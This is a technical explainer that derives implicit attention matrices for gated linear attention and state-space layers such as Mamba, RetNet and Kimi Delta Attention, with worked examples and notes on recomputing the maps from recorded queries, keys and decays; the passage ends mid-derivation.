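# Implicit attention maps in gated linear attention and recurrent models

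## Attention maps and the layers that do not store them

An attention map is a table of numbers that shows how a language model combines the tokens (words or pieces of words) in its input. Each row is for a token that receives information, and each column is for a token that supplies it. Each cell holds an attention weight, which multiplies the supplying token's vector when a layer computes the receiving token's output. Transformers, the design behind most language models since the late 2010s, compute such a table in every attention layer, and researchers have long drawn it as a heatmap.

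Many recent models use recurrent layers in place of most attention layers. A recurrent layer keeps a fixed-size summary of the text, updates it at every token, and never computes an attention map. Researchers can still derive one from the layer's equations, called an implicit attention matrix or hidden attention.

*Modern Neuromorphic AI* (Simeone, 2026) separates intra-token processing, which transforms each token's vector on its own, from inter-token processing, which mixes information between positions. Attention layers and recurrent layers both do inter-token processing, while the rest of a language model works on one token at a time. An early word can therefore influence a later prediction only through one of these mixing layers, which is why people want maps of them.

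### Softmax attention

An attention layer multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices and so obtains a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. The query of the receiving token and the key of a supplying token together determine the weight. The value is what the weight multiplies. For the token at position $i$,

$$o_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i^\top k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{\ell \le i} \exp(q_i^\top k_\ell/\sqrt{d})},$$

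where $d$ is the length of the key vectors. The function that turns the raw products $q_i^\top k_j$ into weights is the softmax. The condition $j \le i$ is the causal mask: a token receives nothing from tokens that come after it, so the upper right half of the map is empty. Every exponential is positive, and the denominator is the sum of all the numerators in the row. Each row is therefore non-negative and sums to one, and a weight of 0.4 means that 40 per cent of the row's total weight falls on one token.

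A layer runs several of these computations in parallel. Each one, called a head, has its own matrices and therefore its own map, so a layer with 32 heads produces 32 maps for one input. In a heatmap for "The trophy does not fit in the suitcase because it is too big", a dark cell in the row for "it" and the column for "trophy" means that the value vector of "trophy" has a large weight in the output for "it".

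Fast implementations compute the weights in small blocks and discard them immediately, so even a transformer rarely keeps the whole map in memory. But each weight is still computed explicitly, and a researcher can have the software return it. Storing all the weights takes a lot of memory for long inputs, since the filled half of a single head's map has about 500 billion cells at a million tokens.

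### Replacing the table with a running sum

Linear attention avoids that cost by a change in the order of summation, which Cerruti, Rieder and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Attention Architectures*, set out step by step. The obstacle is the exponential. It binds each query to each key, because $\exp(q^\top k)$ does not split into a vector that depends on the query alone and a vector that depends on the key alone. Suppose that some function $\phi$ made such a split possible, at least approximately, so that $\exp(q_i^\top k_j/\sqrt{d}) \approx \phi(q_i)^\top \phi(k_j)$. Then the numerator of the attention output becomes

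$$\sum_{j \le i} v_j\, \phi(k_j)^\top \phi(q_i) = \Big(\sum_{j \le i} v_j\, \phi(k_j)^\top\Big)\, \phi(q_i).$$

The bracket on the right does not contain the query, so a layer can build it up one token at a time and multiply it by each new query. The reordering is exact, and any approximation comes from the choice of $\phi$.

Many modern versions also omit the denominator and absorb $\phi$ into the queries and keys, as Lan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models*, point out. They no longer try to imitate softmax closely. What remains is a recurrence of two short equations, here in the notation of Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024), in *Gated Delta Networks*:

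$$S_t = S_{t-1} + v_t k_t^\top, \qquad o_t = S_t q_t.$$

The recurrent state $S_t$ is a matrix with one row for each coordinate of the value vectors and one column for each coordinate of the key vectors. Its size does not depend on the length of the text.

A state with two columns shows how this works. Suppose the first token has the key (1, 0) and the value (3, 5). A later query (1, 0) then returns (3, 5), while the query (0, 1) returns (0, 0). A second token with the key (0, 1) writes to the other column and leaves the first value intact. If a third token has the key (0.6, 0.8) and the value (10, 0), its key overlaps with both earlier keys, so the query (1, 0) now returns (9, 5).

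That interference is the main weakness of the method. Yang and colleagues note that the key dimension limits how many key-value pairs a state can hold without collisions. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning after pretraining, puts the limit at about 128 associations per head for the common 128 × 128 state. Cerruti and colleagues add that plain linear attention also lacks softmax's normalisation, which reweights the contributions for each query, and its exponential, which sharpens the result towards the best match. Plain linear attention also has no way to remove old writes.

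### Decay and other gates

The simplest remedy for stale writes is to shrink the old state before each new one:

$$S_t = \alpha_t S_{t-1} + v_t k_t^\top, \qquad 0 < \alpha_t < 1.$$

If $\alpha_t$ stays at 0.99, a write keeps 37 per cent of its strength after 100 tokens and less than one per cent after 500. If the layer computes $\alpha_t$ from the current token, $\alpha_t$ can also drop to nearly zero at a single position and clear the state. A gate is a factor that the layer computes from the input and uses to scale what it keeps, writes or lets through. The factor $\alpha_t$, which scales the old state, is called the decay.

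Some designs use a single decay per head, which shrinks the whole state matrix at the same rate. Others use a vector of decays, one for each key coordinate, so some columns of the state can persist while others fade. Gated DeltaNet and Kimi Delta Attention (KDA) also change how they write to the state. They use the delta rule, which first subtracts what the state already returns for a key, and another gate sets the strength of that correction.

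Decay makes retrieval worse when little information competes for space in the state, but much better when a lot does. Yang and colleagues trained models of 1.3 billion parameters and tested whether they could retrieve an item from earlier in a long text. The main difference between their DeltaNet and Gated DeltaNet models is that only Gated DeltaNet has decay. On a passkey test at 8,000 tokens, DeltaNet scored 98.8 per cent and Gated DeltaNet scored 91.8. On a harder test, which asks for a number from a 4,000-token text, DeltaNet scored 18.6 per cent and Gated DeltaNet scored 92.2.

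The table lists the best-known members of the family. A channel is one coordinate of the layer's hidden vector.

| Architecture | Decay of the old state | Recurrent state |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RetNet | One constant per head | Matrix per head |
| RWKV | One factor per channel: a learned constant up to version 5, computed from the input since version 6 | Vector in version 4, matrix per head since version 5 |
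| Mamba-1 | Computed from the input, separately for each channel and each coordinate of its state | Short vector per channel |
| Mamba-2 | One input-dependent factor per head | Matrix per head |
| GLA | One input-dependent factor per key coordinate | Matrix per head |
| Griffin | One input-dependent factor per channel | One number per channel |
| HGRN | One input-dependent factor per channel, with a learned lower bound | One number per channel (matrix per head in HGRN2) |
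| Gated DeltaNet | One input-dependent factor per head, plus a gate on the strength of the delta-rule write | Matrix per head |
| Kimi Linear (KDA) | One input-dependent factor per key coordinate, plus a gate on the strength of the delta-rule write | Matrix per head |

GLA stands for Gated Linear Attention, but "gated linear attention model" also refers to the whole family, including Mamba and Gated DeltaNet. RetNet is a borderline case because its decay does not depend on the input. In the layers in the table, once the gate values are fixed, the new state is a linear function of the old one. This linearity makes an implicit attention matrix possible. Older recurrent networks such as the LSTM lack it because they pass their state through a nonlinear function at every step.

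### A growing cache against a fixed state

A transformer that generates text needs the keys and values of all earlier tokens for every new query, so it keeps them in a key-value cache, which grows by one entry per token in each layer. A recurrent layer needs only its fixed-size state. According to *Translating KV Caches Between Hybrid-Attention Language Models* (2026), the Gated DeltaNet layers of Qwen3.5 and the KDA layers of Kimi Linear keep this state and a short window of recent inputs for a convolution between tokens.

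LMSYS (2026), in describing how to serve the KDA-based model Kimi K3, calls the key-value cache append-only because an entry never changes once the model has computed it. A KDA state, by contrast, is a single buffer that the layer overwrites at every token. For attention maps, this difference matters more than the memory saving. With a saved cache and a saved query, a researcher can compute the query's row of softmax weights at any later time. A recurrent state holds the sum of thousands of writes, and a researcher cannot tell from the sum alone which token contributed what.

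Recurrent layers do save memory, though some published figures overstate how much. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) estimates that Kimi K3 needs about 24 GiB of cache at a million tokens, and that full attention in all 93 layers would need about 2.5 TiB, or 107 times as much. The estimate rests on assumed sizes for the state and the compressed cache entries, and its full-attention version appears to store keys and values without compression. K3's remaining attention layers use multi-head latent attention (MLA), a form of softmax attention that caches one compressed vector per token. If all 93 layers used MLA, the cache would take about 93 GiB under the same assumptions. The recurrent layers would then account for a factor of about four, and compression for the rest. Below about 8,000 tokens, the recurrent layers' fixed-size states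 take up more memory than the growing cache, by the same estimate.

### Which models use these layers

Few large models rely on recurrent layers alone, because a fixed-size state retrieves exact details less reliably than a full cache. The usual compromise is a hybrid model, which keeps softmax attention in a minority of layers. Cerruti and colleagues compared pure and hybrid stacks at 350 million parameters and found that hybrids generally reached a lower loss but trained more slowly.

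A ratio of three recurrent layers to one softmax layer has become common. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (Zeng, Feng and Chen, 2026) reports that Qwen3.5-27B, an open model from Alibaba, has 48 Gated DeltaNet layers and 16 softmax layers. Its successor, Qwen3.8 27B, repeats a block of three Gated DeltaNet layers and one attention layer sixteen times, according to its model card. Kimi Linear, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, also combines KDA with softmax layers at 3:1. The survey *KV Cache Optimization Strategies for Scalable and Efficient LLM Inference* (2026) reports that Moonshot found this ratio to be the best balance of efficiency and accuracy. Moonshot then scaled the design up to 2.8 trillion parameters in Kimi K3, which has 69 KDA layers and 24 MLA layers, according to its model card.

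Other developers have adopted KDA too. GLM-5.3-Flash has 34 KDA layers and 11 attention layers, according to Raschka's *GLM-5.3-Flash Architecture Notes*. The developers of AliceAI-Foundation-80B chose KDA after trials on models of 5 to 15 billion parameters, again with three KDA layers for each attention layer. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that switching from Gated DeltaNet to KDA lowered the loss by about 0.02 and raised mathematics scores by two to six percentage points.

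Some models use even fewer softmax layers. *Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026) gives a 7:1 ratio of linear to softmax layers for Ring-2.5-1T. IBM's Granite-4.0-H models, which Zeng and colleagues also study, use Mamba-2 and keep only four softmax layers out of 40. *HySparse* (2026) notes that Nvidia's Nemotron family and the Jamba models also mix Mamba layers with self-attention.

The latest releases limit the softmax layers in another way. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* reports that the model keeps all 69 KDA layers and replaces the 24 MLA layers with sparse attention, in which each query draws on at most 2,048 earlier positions. Qwen made a similar change in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, replacing the full-attention layers, which were one in four, with a sparse version during continued pretraining. In a long text, most cells of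 the remaining softmax maps are therefore zero.

A researcher who opens one of these models with the usual heatmap tools sees only a quarter of its mixing layers, or a tenth in Granite. In Qwen3.8 27B, the tools miss 48 layers with 48 value heads each, or 2,304 heads. This matters because there is good evidence that the recurrent layers don't just smooth over local context and leave the real lookup to the softmax layers.

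Zeng and colleagues gave hybrid models a dictionary of eight word pairs, such as "mango=wood", and asked for the value of one key. In Qwen3.5-9B, the lookup first succeeds at a softmax layer, the twentieth of 32 layers, which places 0.83 of its attention on the right entry. When the researchers silenced the three Gated DeltaNet layers just before it, that figure fell to 0.06, although later softmax layers still recovered the answer. They then replaced the output of those three layers, at the final position only, with their output from a prompt that asked about a different key. In 99 of 100 prompt pairs, the model gave the other prompt's answer. The recurrent layers had therefore determined which entry the softmax layer would retrieve. A softmax map shows the retrieved entry and can look complete, but it can omit this earlier step. The task is small and artificial, and the result does not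 show that an implicit map of the recurrent layers would have revealed their role.

Word order is another case. Kimi K3's MLA layers have no position encoding, and developers of the serving software SGLang write that position comes implicitly from the KDA recurrence. To learn how K3 tells "dog bites man" from "man bites dog", one therefore has to look at the KDA layers.

A softmax attention layer computes its weights and uses them to produce its output, though researchers dispute whether those weights explain a prediction. A recurrent layer computes no such weights. But if we hold its gates at the values they took on a given text, its output equals a sum over earlier tokens with a definite coefficient for each, and these coefficients form a table of the same shape as a softmax attention map. In what sense, then, does the layer have an attention map?

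## The implicit attention matrix of a linear recurrence

A recurrent layer has an attention map in an algebraic sense: we obtain the coefficients if we substitute its update rule into itself step by step. The easiest case is a single channel, in which each token supplies one number $x_t$ and the layer returns one number $y_t$. Papers on Mamba write the recurrence as

$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t h_t.$$

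The recurrent state $h_t$ is a column of $N$ numbers. The matrix $A_t$ determines what remains of the old state, the column $B_t$ determines how $x_t$ enters the new state, and the row $C_t$ determines how the layer reads its output from the new state. Researchers call layers of this form state space models. Mamba's version is "selective", meaning it recomputes $A_t$, $B_t$ and $C_t$ from the text at every token.

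### Unrolling one channel

The state starts at zero, so the first three steps give

$$\begin{aligned} h_1 &= B_1x_1,\\ h_2 &= A_2B_1x_1 + B_2x_2,\\ h_3 &= A_3A_2B_1x_1 + A_3B_2x_2 + B_3x_3. \end{aligned}$$

Each step multiplies everything already in the state by one more $A$ and adds one new term. By step $i$, the input $x_j$ therefore carries the factors $A_{j+1}$ to $A_i$. Multiplying the state by $C_i$ gives the output:

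$$y_i = \sum_{j \le i} M_{ij}\, x_j, \qquad M_{ij} = C_i\,(A_i A_{i-1} \cdots A_{j+1})\,B_j.$$

$M_{ij}$ is a row times square matrices times a column, so it is a single number. The layer multiplies token $j$'s input by this number when it computes token $i$'s output, which makes it an attention weight by definition. When $j = i$, there are no $A$ factors and the weight is $C_iB_i$. Tokens after $i$ do not appear in the sum, so the layer needs no separate causal mask. For a text of $L$ tokens, these weights fill the lower triangle of an $L \times L$ matrix $M$, and the whole computation is $y = Mx$. *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models* (Ali, Zimerman and Wolf, 2024) derives this matrix for Mamba-1 and calls it hidden attention.

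Dao and Gu (2024), in *Transformers are SSMs*, match $C_i$ to the query, $B_j$ to the key and $x_j$ to the value of an attention layer. The product of the $A$ factors has no counterpart in the softmax formula. The layer computes it from the tokens after $j$, up to and including $i$, so every token between the two positions affects the weight, whereas the raw score in a softmax layer depends only on the pair's query and key.

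### One row worked by hand

Suppose that the state is a single number. The decays at steps 2 and 3 are 0.5 and 0.9, the three values of $B$ are 1, 2 and −1, and $C_3$ is 1. The third row of the map is then

$$M_{31} = 0.9 \times 0.5 \times 1 = 0.45, \qquad M_{32} = 0.9 \times 2 = 1.8, \qquad M_{33} = -1.$$

We can check this with inputs of 10, 1 and 2. The weighted sum is 4.5 + 1.8 − 2 = 4.3. The recurrence has a state of 10 after the first input, 0.5 × 10 + 2 × 1 = 7 after the second, and 0.9 × 7 − 1 × 2 = 4.3 after the third.

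This row sums to 1.25 and contains a negative number, so 0.45 is not a 45 per cent share. Both features are normal for these layers. The row need not sum to 1 because the formula never divides by its total. The signs come from $B$ and $C$, which Mamba-1 computes with plain linear projections that can return numbers of either sign. Mamba's decays lie between 0 and 1, so with a one-number state they can shrink a weight but not change its sign.

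Dao and Gu tried restoring the missing denominator in Mamba-2. They appended a constant 1 to every value vector so that the layer would also compute the sum of its weights. Most variants became unstable in training. With a ReLU activation, which keeps the weights from going negative, adding the denominator lowered perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) from 11.73 to 11.64. The standard version without a denominator scored 11.66, so Dao and Gu left the denominator out.

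The recurrence also limits the form of the implicit map, because once the state has merged the first two inputs into one number, no later token can change the ratio of their weights. In the example, if $C_2$ is also 1, the second row is (0.5, 2) and the third row begins with 0.45 and 1.8, so the ratio is 1 to 4 in both rows.

A state with $N$ coordinates loosens this constraint but does not remove it. Tokens up to some position $s$ can affect later tokens only through the $N$ numbers in $h_s$, so in the block with rows after $s$ and columns up to $s$, every row is a combination of the same $N$ patterns. Dao and Gu state this as a theorem: every rectangular block on or below the diagonal has rank at most $N$, a property called semiseparability. With $N = 16$, a common setting for Mamba-1, a thousand later tokens can have a thousand different rows over the first half of a text, but all of them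 are combinations of the same 16 patterns. In layers with a matrix state, $N$ is the key dimension, which is also why a 128 × 128 state is limited to about 128 associations. Softmax maps avoid the rank limit because, as Dao and Gu note, the exponential corresponds to a feature map with infinitely many coordinates.

### Four layers as special cases

Layers with a matrix state unroll in the same way. The update $S_t = \alpha_t S_{t-1} + v_t k_t^\top$ leads to

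$$o_i = \sum_{j \le i} (\alpha_i \cdots \alpha_{j+1})\,(q_i^\top k_j)\, v_j,$$

and the number in front of $v_j$ multiplies all coordinates of the value vector alike. Such a layer therefore has one map per head, as a transformer does.

| Layer | Weight from token $j$ to token $i$ | Maps in one layer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain linear attention | $q_i^\top k_j$ | One per head |
| RetNet | $\gamma^{\,i-j}\, q_i^\top k_j$ | One per head |
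| Mamba-2 | $(\alpha_i \cdots \alpha_{j+1})\, C_i B_j$ | One per head |
| Mamba-1 | $\sum_m C_i[m]\,(A_i[m] \cdots A_{j+1}[m])\,B_j[m]$ | One per channel |

In plain linear attention, a match from the start of a long text counts as much as one from the previous sentence.

RetNet multiplies a weight by a constant decay $\gamma$ for every token of distance. *Retentive Network* (Sun, Dong and colleagues, 2023) gives each head its own $\gamma$. In the paper's experiments the values ranged from 31/32 to 511/512, so with equal query-key products a weight halves about every 22 tokens in the head that decays fastest and about every 355 in the one that decays slowest. RetNet also rotates its queries and keys by an angle that grows with position, so the product $q_i^\top k_j$ depends on distance too.

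Because Mamba-2's input-dependent decay is still a single number per head, it can move out of the middle of the formula, and the map splits into two tables that the layer multiplies cell by cell:

$$M = L \circ (CB^\top), \qquad L_{ij} = \alpha_i \cdots \alpha_{j+1} \quad (j \le i).$$

The implicit attention matrix is the elementwise product of two matrices, one containing the query-key products and the other, $L$, containing the decay between each pair of positions. This is masked linear attention with $L$ in place of the usual mask of ones. Dao and Gu call this correspondence structured state space duality. The recurrence and the matrix form compute the same function, but the recurrence takes time proportional to the length of the text, while the matrix form takes time proportional to its square.

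Their motive was speed rather than explanation. Modern chips multiply matrices very quickly, but a step-by-step recurrence makes little use of that. The training algorithm for Mamba-2 therefore uses both forms. It cuts the text into blocks (64 tokens by default in the published listing), computes the table explicitly within each block, and passes the recurrent state from one block to the next. Training code of this kind does compute part of the attention map, in small squares along the diagonal, and then discards it. It never computes the cells that link distant blocks.

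Mamba-2's heads also resemble each other more than transformer heads do. In the 125-million-parameter model that Dao and Gu tested, the 24 heads in each layer share one set of queries and keys, whereas each head of a standard transformer can have its own. Their maps differ only in their decay and in a positive factor that scales each write, so a cell that is negative in one head's map is negative in all 24. Dao and Gu kept this arrangement because it gave a lower perplexity, 11.66 against 12.06 for a version in which every head had its own queries and keys. That version had 15 layers instead of 24, to keep the number of parameters about equal.

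### Mamba-1 and its hundreds of maps

In Mamba-1, the decay differs between the coordinates of a channel's state, so it can't be factored out of the sum over coordinates as it can in Mamba-2. Each attention weight is therefore a sum of $N$ terms, one per coordinate, each with its own decay. GLA's weights have the same form, but GLA has one map per head rather than one per channel.

Mamba-1 also ties its gates together. For every token and channel it computes one positive number, the step size $\Delta_t$, and uses it twice. The decay of coordinate $m$ is $\exp(-\lambda[m]\,\Delta_t)$, where $\lambda[m]$ is a learned positive constant, and the write is $B_t = \Delta_t b_t$, where $b_t$ comes from a linear projection. The weight becomes

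$$M_{ij} = \sum_{m=1}^{N} C_i[m]\, \exp\!\Big(-\lambda[m]\,(\Delta_{j+1} + \cdots + \Delta_i)\Big)\, \Delta_j\, b_j[m].$$

With $\lambda = 1$, a token with step size 0.1 keeps 90 per cent of the old state and writes at a tenth of the normal strength. A token with step size 3 keeps 5 per cent and writes at three times the normal strength. A large step therefore strengthens the token's own column in the map and weakens every column to its left from the token's row downwards.

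To make the formula easier to read, Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2025), in the conference version of their paper, replace the function that produces $\Delta_t$ with a ReLU. Some step sizes then become exactly zero, and the corresponding tokens add nothing to the state and leave earlier contributions undiminished. The exact map still requires the original function, softplus, a smooth curve that never reaches zero. The conference version also calls the layer causal linear attention, whereas the 2024 version called it causal self-attention. The newer label is better because the layer has no softmax.

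Channels in the same layer can differ greatly in how far back they reach. In *LongMamba*, Ye, Xia and colleagues (2025) drew the maps of five channels in the twelfth layer of a 130-million-parameter Mamba and marked every weight above 0.001. On a text of 2,000 tokens, the length used in training, three channels reached back only a short distance, while two covered nearly the whole text. Those two did not reach further on 16,000 tokens, because the step sizes add up inside the exponential in the formula, so the decay factor over a long stretch shrinks towards zero.

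Ye and colleagues then used the formula to repair the models by making the far-reaching channels skip every token whose step size fell below a threshold, so that it neither wrote to the state nor faded it. In the best case, this raised accuracy on LongBench-E, a set of long-text tasks, to 4.8 times that of the unmodified model, without any retraining. This is decent evidence that the decay factor in the map describes a real bottleneck. The repair did not examine individual cells, so it provides no evidence about them.

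The number of maps in such a layer depends on what one counts as a map. Ali and colleagues count each of the $N$ terms in the sum as a separate matrix, so a layer with $D$ channels has $DN$ matrices, compared with $H$ in a transformer layer with $H$ heads. They compare two small image models, Vision-Mamba-Tiny, which has 384 channels, and the transformer DeiT-Tiny, which has 3 heads. The ratio of channels to heads is 128, which they round to 100 to get about $100N$ times as many matrices as in a transformer layer. With $N = 16$, the Vision-Mamba-Tiny layer has 6,144 matrices and the DeiT-Tiny layer has 3.

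This figure is correct as a count of terms, but it overstates the number of maps to inspect. The layer adds the $N$ inner matrices together before they multiply anything, so each channel has one map, and the total is 384. These maps are closely related because, as Ali and colleagues point out, all channels share the projections behind the queries and keys and differ only through $\lambda$ and $\Delta$. Dao and Gu likewise describe Mamba-1 as a layer whose heads are one coordinate wide and share their queries and keys. A transformer head applies one map to a whole value vector, often of 64 coordinates, so the gap disappears if we count maps per coordinate, since both designs then have exactly one.

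### When mixing counts as attention

Ali and colleagues say that a layer has attention if its coefficients between different tokens depend on the input. Being able to write the layer as $y = Mx$ is not enough. A layer that averages the last three tokens can be written this way, with a fixed weight of one third on each, but would not normally be called attention. Their definition excludes such fixed mixers, as well as operations that treat each token on its own.

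In S4, a 2021 predecessor of Mamba, the implicit attention matrix does not depend on the text. $A$, $B$ and $C$ are learned constants, so the weight $CA^{i-j}B$ depends only on the distance between the two tokens. Some later designs, such as GSS, keep a fixed filter of this kind and multiply its output by a gate that depends on the input. The gate scales a whole row up or down, but the proportions within the row stay the same for every text. Ali and colleagues still classify this as fixed mixing. Mamba's matrix does depend on the text, because Mamba computes its decays, keys and queries from it.

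RetNet's decay is as fixed as S4's, but RetNet still meets the criterion because its queries and keys depend on the content of the tokens. In a head with $\gamma = 0.9$, the decay between two tokens that are two positions apart is 0.81 in every text. If their query-key product is 1 in one text and −0.5 in another, the weight is 0.81 in the first and −0.405 in the second, whereas in S4 it would be the same in both. Plain linear attention, which has no decay, meets the criterion for the same reason. Sun and colleagues note that if RetNet's queries and keys ignored the content of the tokens, the layer would reduce to S4.

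However, a single yes-or-no criterion hides a difference in how RetNet and Mamba maps depend on the text. RetNet can match content, but no token can change its decay rate. In Mamba, a token such as a paragraph break could in principle produce a decay factor near zero, which would bring the entries in all earlier columns close to zero from that row onward.

The boundary of the classification also depends on whether the gates count as part of the mixer. Suppose that a layer has a fixed filter $f$, with a gate $u$ before it and a gate $g$ after it, so that the weight is $g_i f_{i-j} u_j$. Read literally, the classification excludes this layer from attention, because the filter is fixed and each gate acts on one token at a time. Yet if $f$ is a constant decay, the formula is the same as RetNet's with a one-dimensional key.

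Ali and colleagues suspect that input-dependent mixing lets Mamba, unlike earlier state space models, match transformers at in-context learning (picking up a task from examples in the prompt). They do not test this experimentally.

They do offer a proof that a Mamba channel can compute something that a single attention head cannot. The task is to count the current run of ones in a string of ones and zeros. For the string 1, 1, 0, 1, 1 the answers are 1, 2, 0, 1, 2. A one-number state solves it if the input itself serves as the decay:

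$$h_t = x_t h_{t-1} + x_t.$$

The fifth row of the map is (0, 0, 1, 1, 1) because the decay of zero at the third token erases everything before it. This illustrates what input-dependent decay adds. The comparison with attention is limited, however, because the attention head in the proof receives one number per token and no information about position. It gives the same final output for 0, 1, 1 and 1, 0, 1, since both strings contain the same digits and end in the same digit, but the correct final answers are 2 and 1. Practical transformers, by contrast, can represent order. The other half of the theorem, that one Mamba channel can compute whatever one attention head can, holds only for attention without the softmax.

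### What the matrix reproduces

The map is exact for the recurrence itself. If a researcher runs the layer on a text, records every $A_t$, $B_t$ and $C_t$, and builds $M$ from them, multiplying $M$ by the inputs gives the layer's output, up to rounding error. The method doesn't require training a second model to imitate the first.

The map is exact for only one text at a time, because $M$ depends on the input that it multiplies. To use it, we freeze the gates and other input-dependent factors at their recorded values. In the three-token example, doubling the first input from 10 to 20 raises the output from 4.3 to 8.8 if these factors stay frozen. In a real layer, a different first token would also change $B_1$, so the output would differ from 8.8. The weight of 0.45 therefore describes the first token's part in a sum that the layer has already computed, and we can't use it to predict the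 effect of replacing the token.

The map also covers only the recurrence, not the rest of the layer. In a Mamba block, a short convolution mixes each token with the few tokens before it ahead of the recurrence, so $x_j$ also contains information from the tokens just before $j$. After the recurrence, the block multiplies $y_i$ by an output gate and mixes the channels in a final projection. If the gate for a channel is close to zero at position $i$, even large weights in row $i$ of that channel's map have almost no effect on the rest of the model.

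## Recomputing a map that was never stored

Computing an implicit attention weight requires the receiving token's query, the supplying token's key and every decay between the two tokens. Whether a researcher still has these values depends on how the model processed the text and what the software saved.

### Stored, recomputable and lost

Some transformer code stores the attention map and returns it on request. FlashAttention, a widely used GPU implementation, discards the attention weights as it goes, but they can be recomputed from the cached keys and a recorded query. *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for explaining a model's responses that relies on this recomputation. The method first sweeps over small tiles of the map to collect statistics for each row, then rebuilds the weights one tile at a time in later sweeps, using the same small workspace.

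A researcher can also recompute a linear layer's map when the layer reads a whole prompt in one pass. During the pass, the software holds the queries, keys and gates of all the prompt's tokens as ordinary arrays. It frees these arrays soon after the layer produces its output, so the researcher has to copy them before then.

When a model generates text one token at a time, each recurrent layer updates its state and discards the token's query, key and gates, so the map is lost. *Sparse Prefix Caching for Hybrid and Recurrent LLM Serving* (2026) proposes that serving software save copies of the state at a few positions and recompute the states between them. *HiState* (2026) notes that the software cannot cut a saved state back to an earlier position, so it has to recompute the missing state from the text.

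### Two histories, one state

A small example proves that the state alone cannot give the map. Take a linear attention layer with no decay, and let every value equal its key, so that each token adds $kk^\top$ to the state. In history A the two keys are (1, 0) and (0, 1). In history B they are $(1, 1)/\sqrt2$ and $(1, -1)/\sqrt2$. The states are

$$S_A = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} = I, \qquad S_B = \frac12\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix} + \frac12\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix} = I.$$

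Both histories leave the identity matrix as the state, so the layer gives the same output for any given query after either one. But for the query (1, 0), the attention weights are 1 and 0 in history A and about 0.71 and 0.71 in history B. In A, the output (1, 0) comes entirely from the first token. In B, the two tokens contribute (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5), which add up to the same output. Trying more queries cannot show which history occurred, because the outputs depend on the history only through the state.

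The same trick works on any two tokens in a layer without decay. Replacing their keys with $(k_1+k_2)/\sqrt2$ and $(k_1-k_2)/\sqrt2$, and their values likewise, leaves the state unchanged because the cross terms cancel. Decay adds another ambiguity because, if every step halves the state, a write from three steps ago contributes the same amount to the state as a write one eighth as strong at the current step.

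The state does contain some information about its history. Nazari and Rusch (2026) prove in *On State Reduction in Linear Attention* that its rank cannot exceed the number of independent keys or values written to it, so the identity matrix in the example must come from at least two tokens. They could also often remove about half of the key and query channels from trained models with only a modest loss in language modelling performance. Trained states may therefore hold even less information about the past than their size allows.

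The state does not retain the individual queries, keys and gates, but a researcher who has kept the prompt and the generated tokens can recompute them. The researcher feeds all the tokens back to the model as one long prompt and records the queries, keys and gates during that run.

### What to record

| Layer | Record for each token | Read from the model's parameters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain linear attention | Query and key of each head | Nothing |
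| RetNet | Query and key of each head | One decay per head |
| GLA | Query, key and one decay per key coordinate | Nothing |
| Mamba-2 | $B$, $C$ and one step size per head | One decay rate per head |
| Mamba-1 | $B$, $C$ and one step size per channel | One decay rate per channel and state coordinate |
| Gated DeltaNet, KDA | Query, key, decay and write strength of each head | Nothing |

The delta-rule layers in the last row need a different algorithm because later tokens change what earlier ones wrote. The values do not affect the weights in any of these layers, but recording them allows the easiest check for mistakes, which is to multiply the finished map by the values and compare the result with the recurrence's output.

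For Mamba-1, it is better to record the step sizes than the decays. *Ophiology or how the Mamba architecture works* explains that the decay has an entry for each state coordinate of each channel, so with 16 coordinates the decays take 16 times as much space as the step sizes that produce them.

A recording also saves computation later. *FrontierReplay* (Wang and Wang, 2026) describes a caching system that logs the inputs of the recurrent layers and later reruns only the state updates. This replay skips the attention layers, the feed-forward layers and the output projections, and takes 6 to 37 times less computation per token than running the full model again. The system logs keys, values and gates, plus the inputs that the short convolution needs at the edges of the log. It doesn't log queries, because replay never computes the layers' outputs, but recomputing a map would require the queries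 too. Production systems have little reason to keep such logs for long. Wang and Wang limit theirs to a window of 1,024 tokens and release it once they have the state they need.

### From the log to a row of weights

For layers with diagonal decays, which scale each key coordinate separately, the calculation starts with running sums of the logarithms of the decays:

$$G_t[m] = \log \alpha_1[m] + \cdots + \log \alpha_t[m].$$

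The product of all the decays after token $j$, up to and including token $i$, then becomes a difference of two sums, and the weight is

$$M_{ij} = \sum_m q_i[m]\,k_j[m]\,\exp\!\big(G_i[m] - G_j[m]\big).$$

To get row $i$, we subtract each earlier token's running sum from token $i$'s, take exponentials, multiply by the query and the keys, and sum over the coordinates. Mamba-2 has one running sum per head. In Mamba-1, $G_t[m]$ is the running sum of the channel's step sizes times $-\lambda[m]$. In the earlier three-token example, the decays 0.5 and 0.9 have logarithms of about −0.69 and −0.11, and the exponential of their sum is 0.45, the product of the two decays.

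Storing the running product of the decays and dividing one entry by another fails on long texts. With a decay of 0.9 at every token, the running product falls to about $10^{-46}$ after 1,000 tokens, which a 32-bit floating-point number rounds to zero. The decay factor between the last two tokens should be 0.9, but the computer divides zero by zero.

The division is fast. After multiplying each query by its running product and dividing each key by its own, a single matrix multiplication gives the whole table. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) explain in *Gated Linear Attention Transformers with Hardware-Efficient Training* that the divided keys explode, so they use differences of logarithms instead, which are safe because the exponent is never positive when $j \le i$. But with a decay for every key coordinate, this method needs a separate exponential for every coordinate of every token pair,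 which makes poor use of hardware designed for matrix multiplication.

Working in chunks gives most of the speed without the overflow. Pick a boundary $c$ between the two tokens and split the decay there:

$$\exp(G_i - G_j) = \exp(G_i - G_c)\,\exp(G_c - G_j), \qquad j \le c \le i.$$

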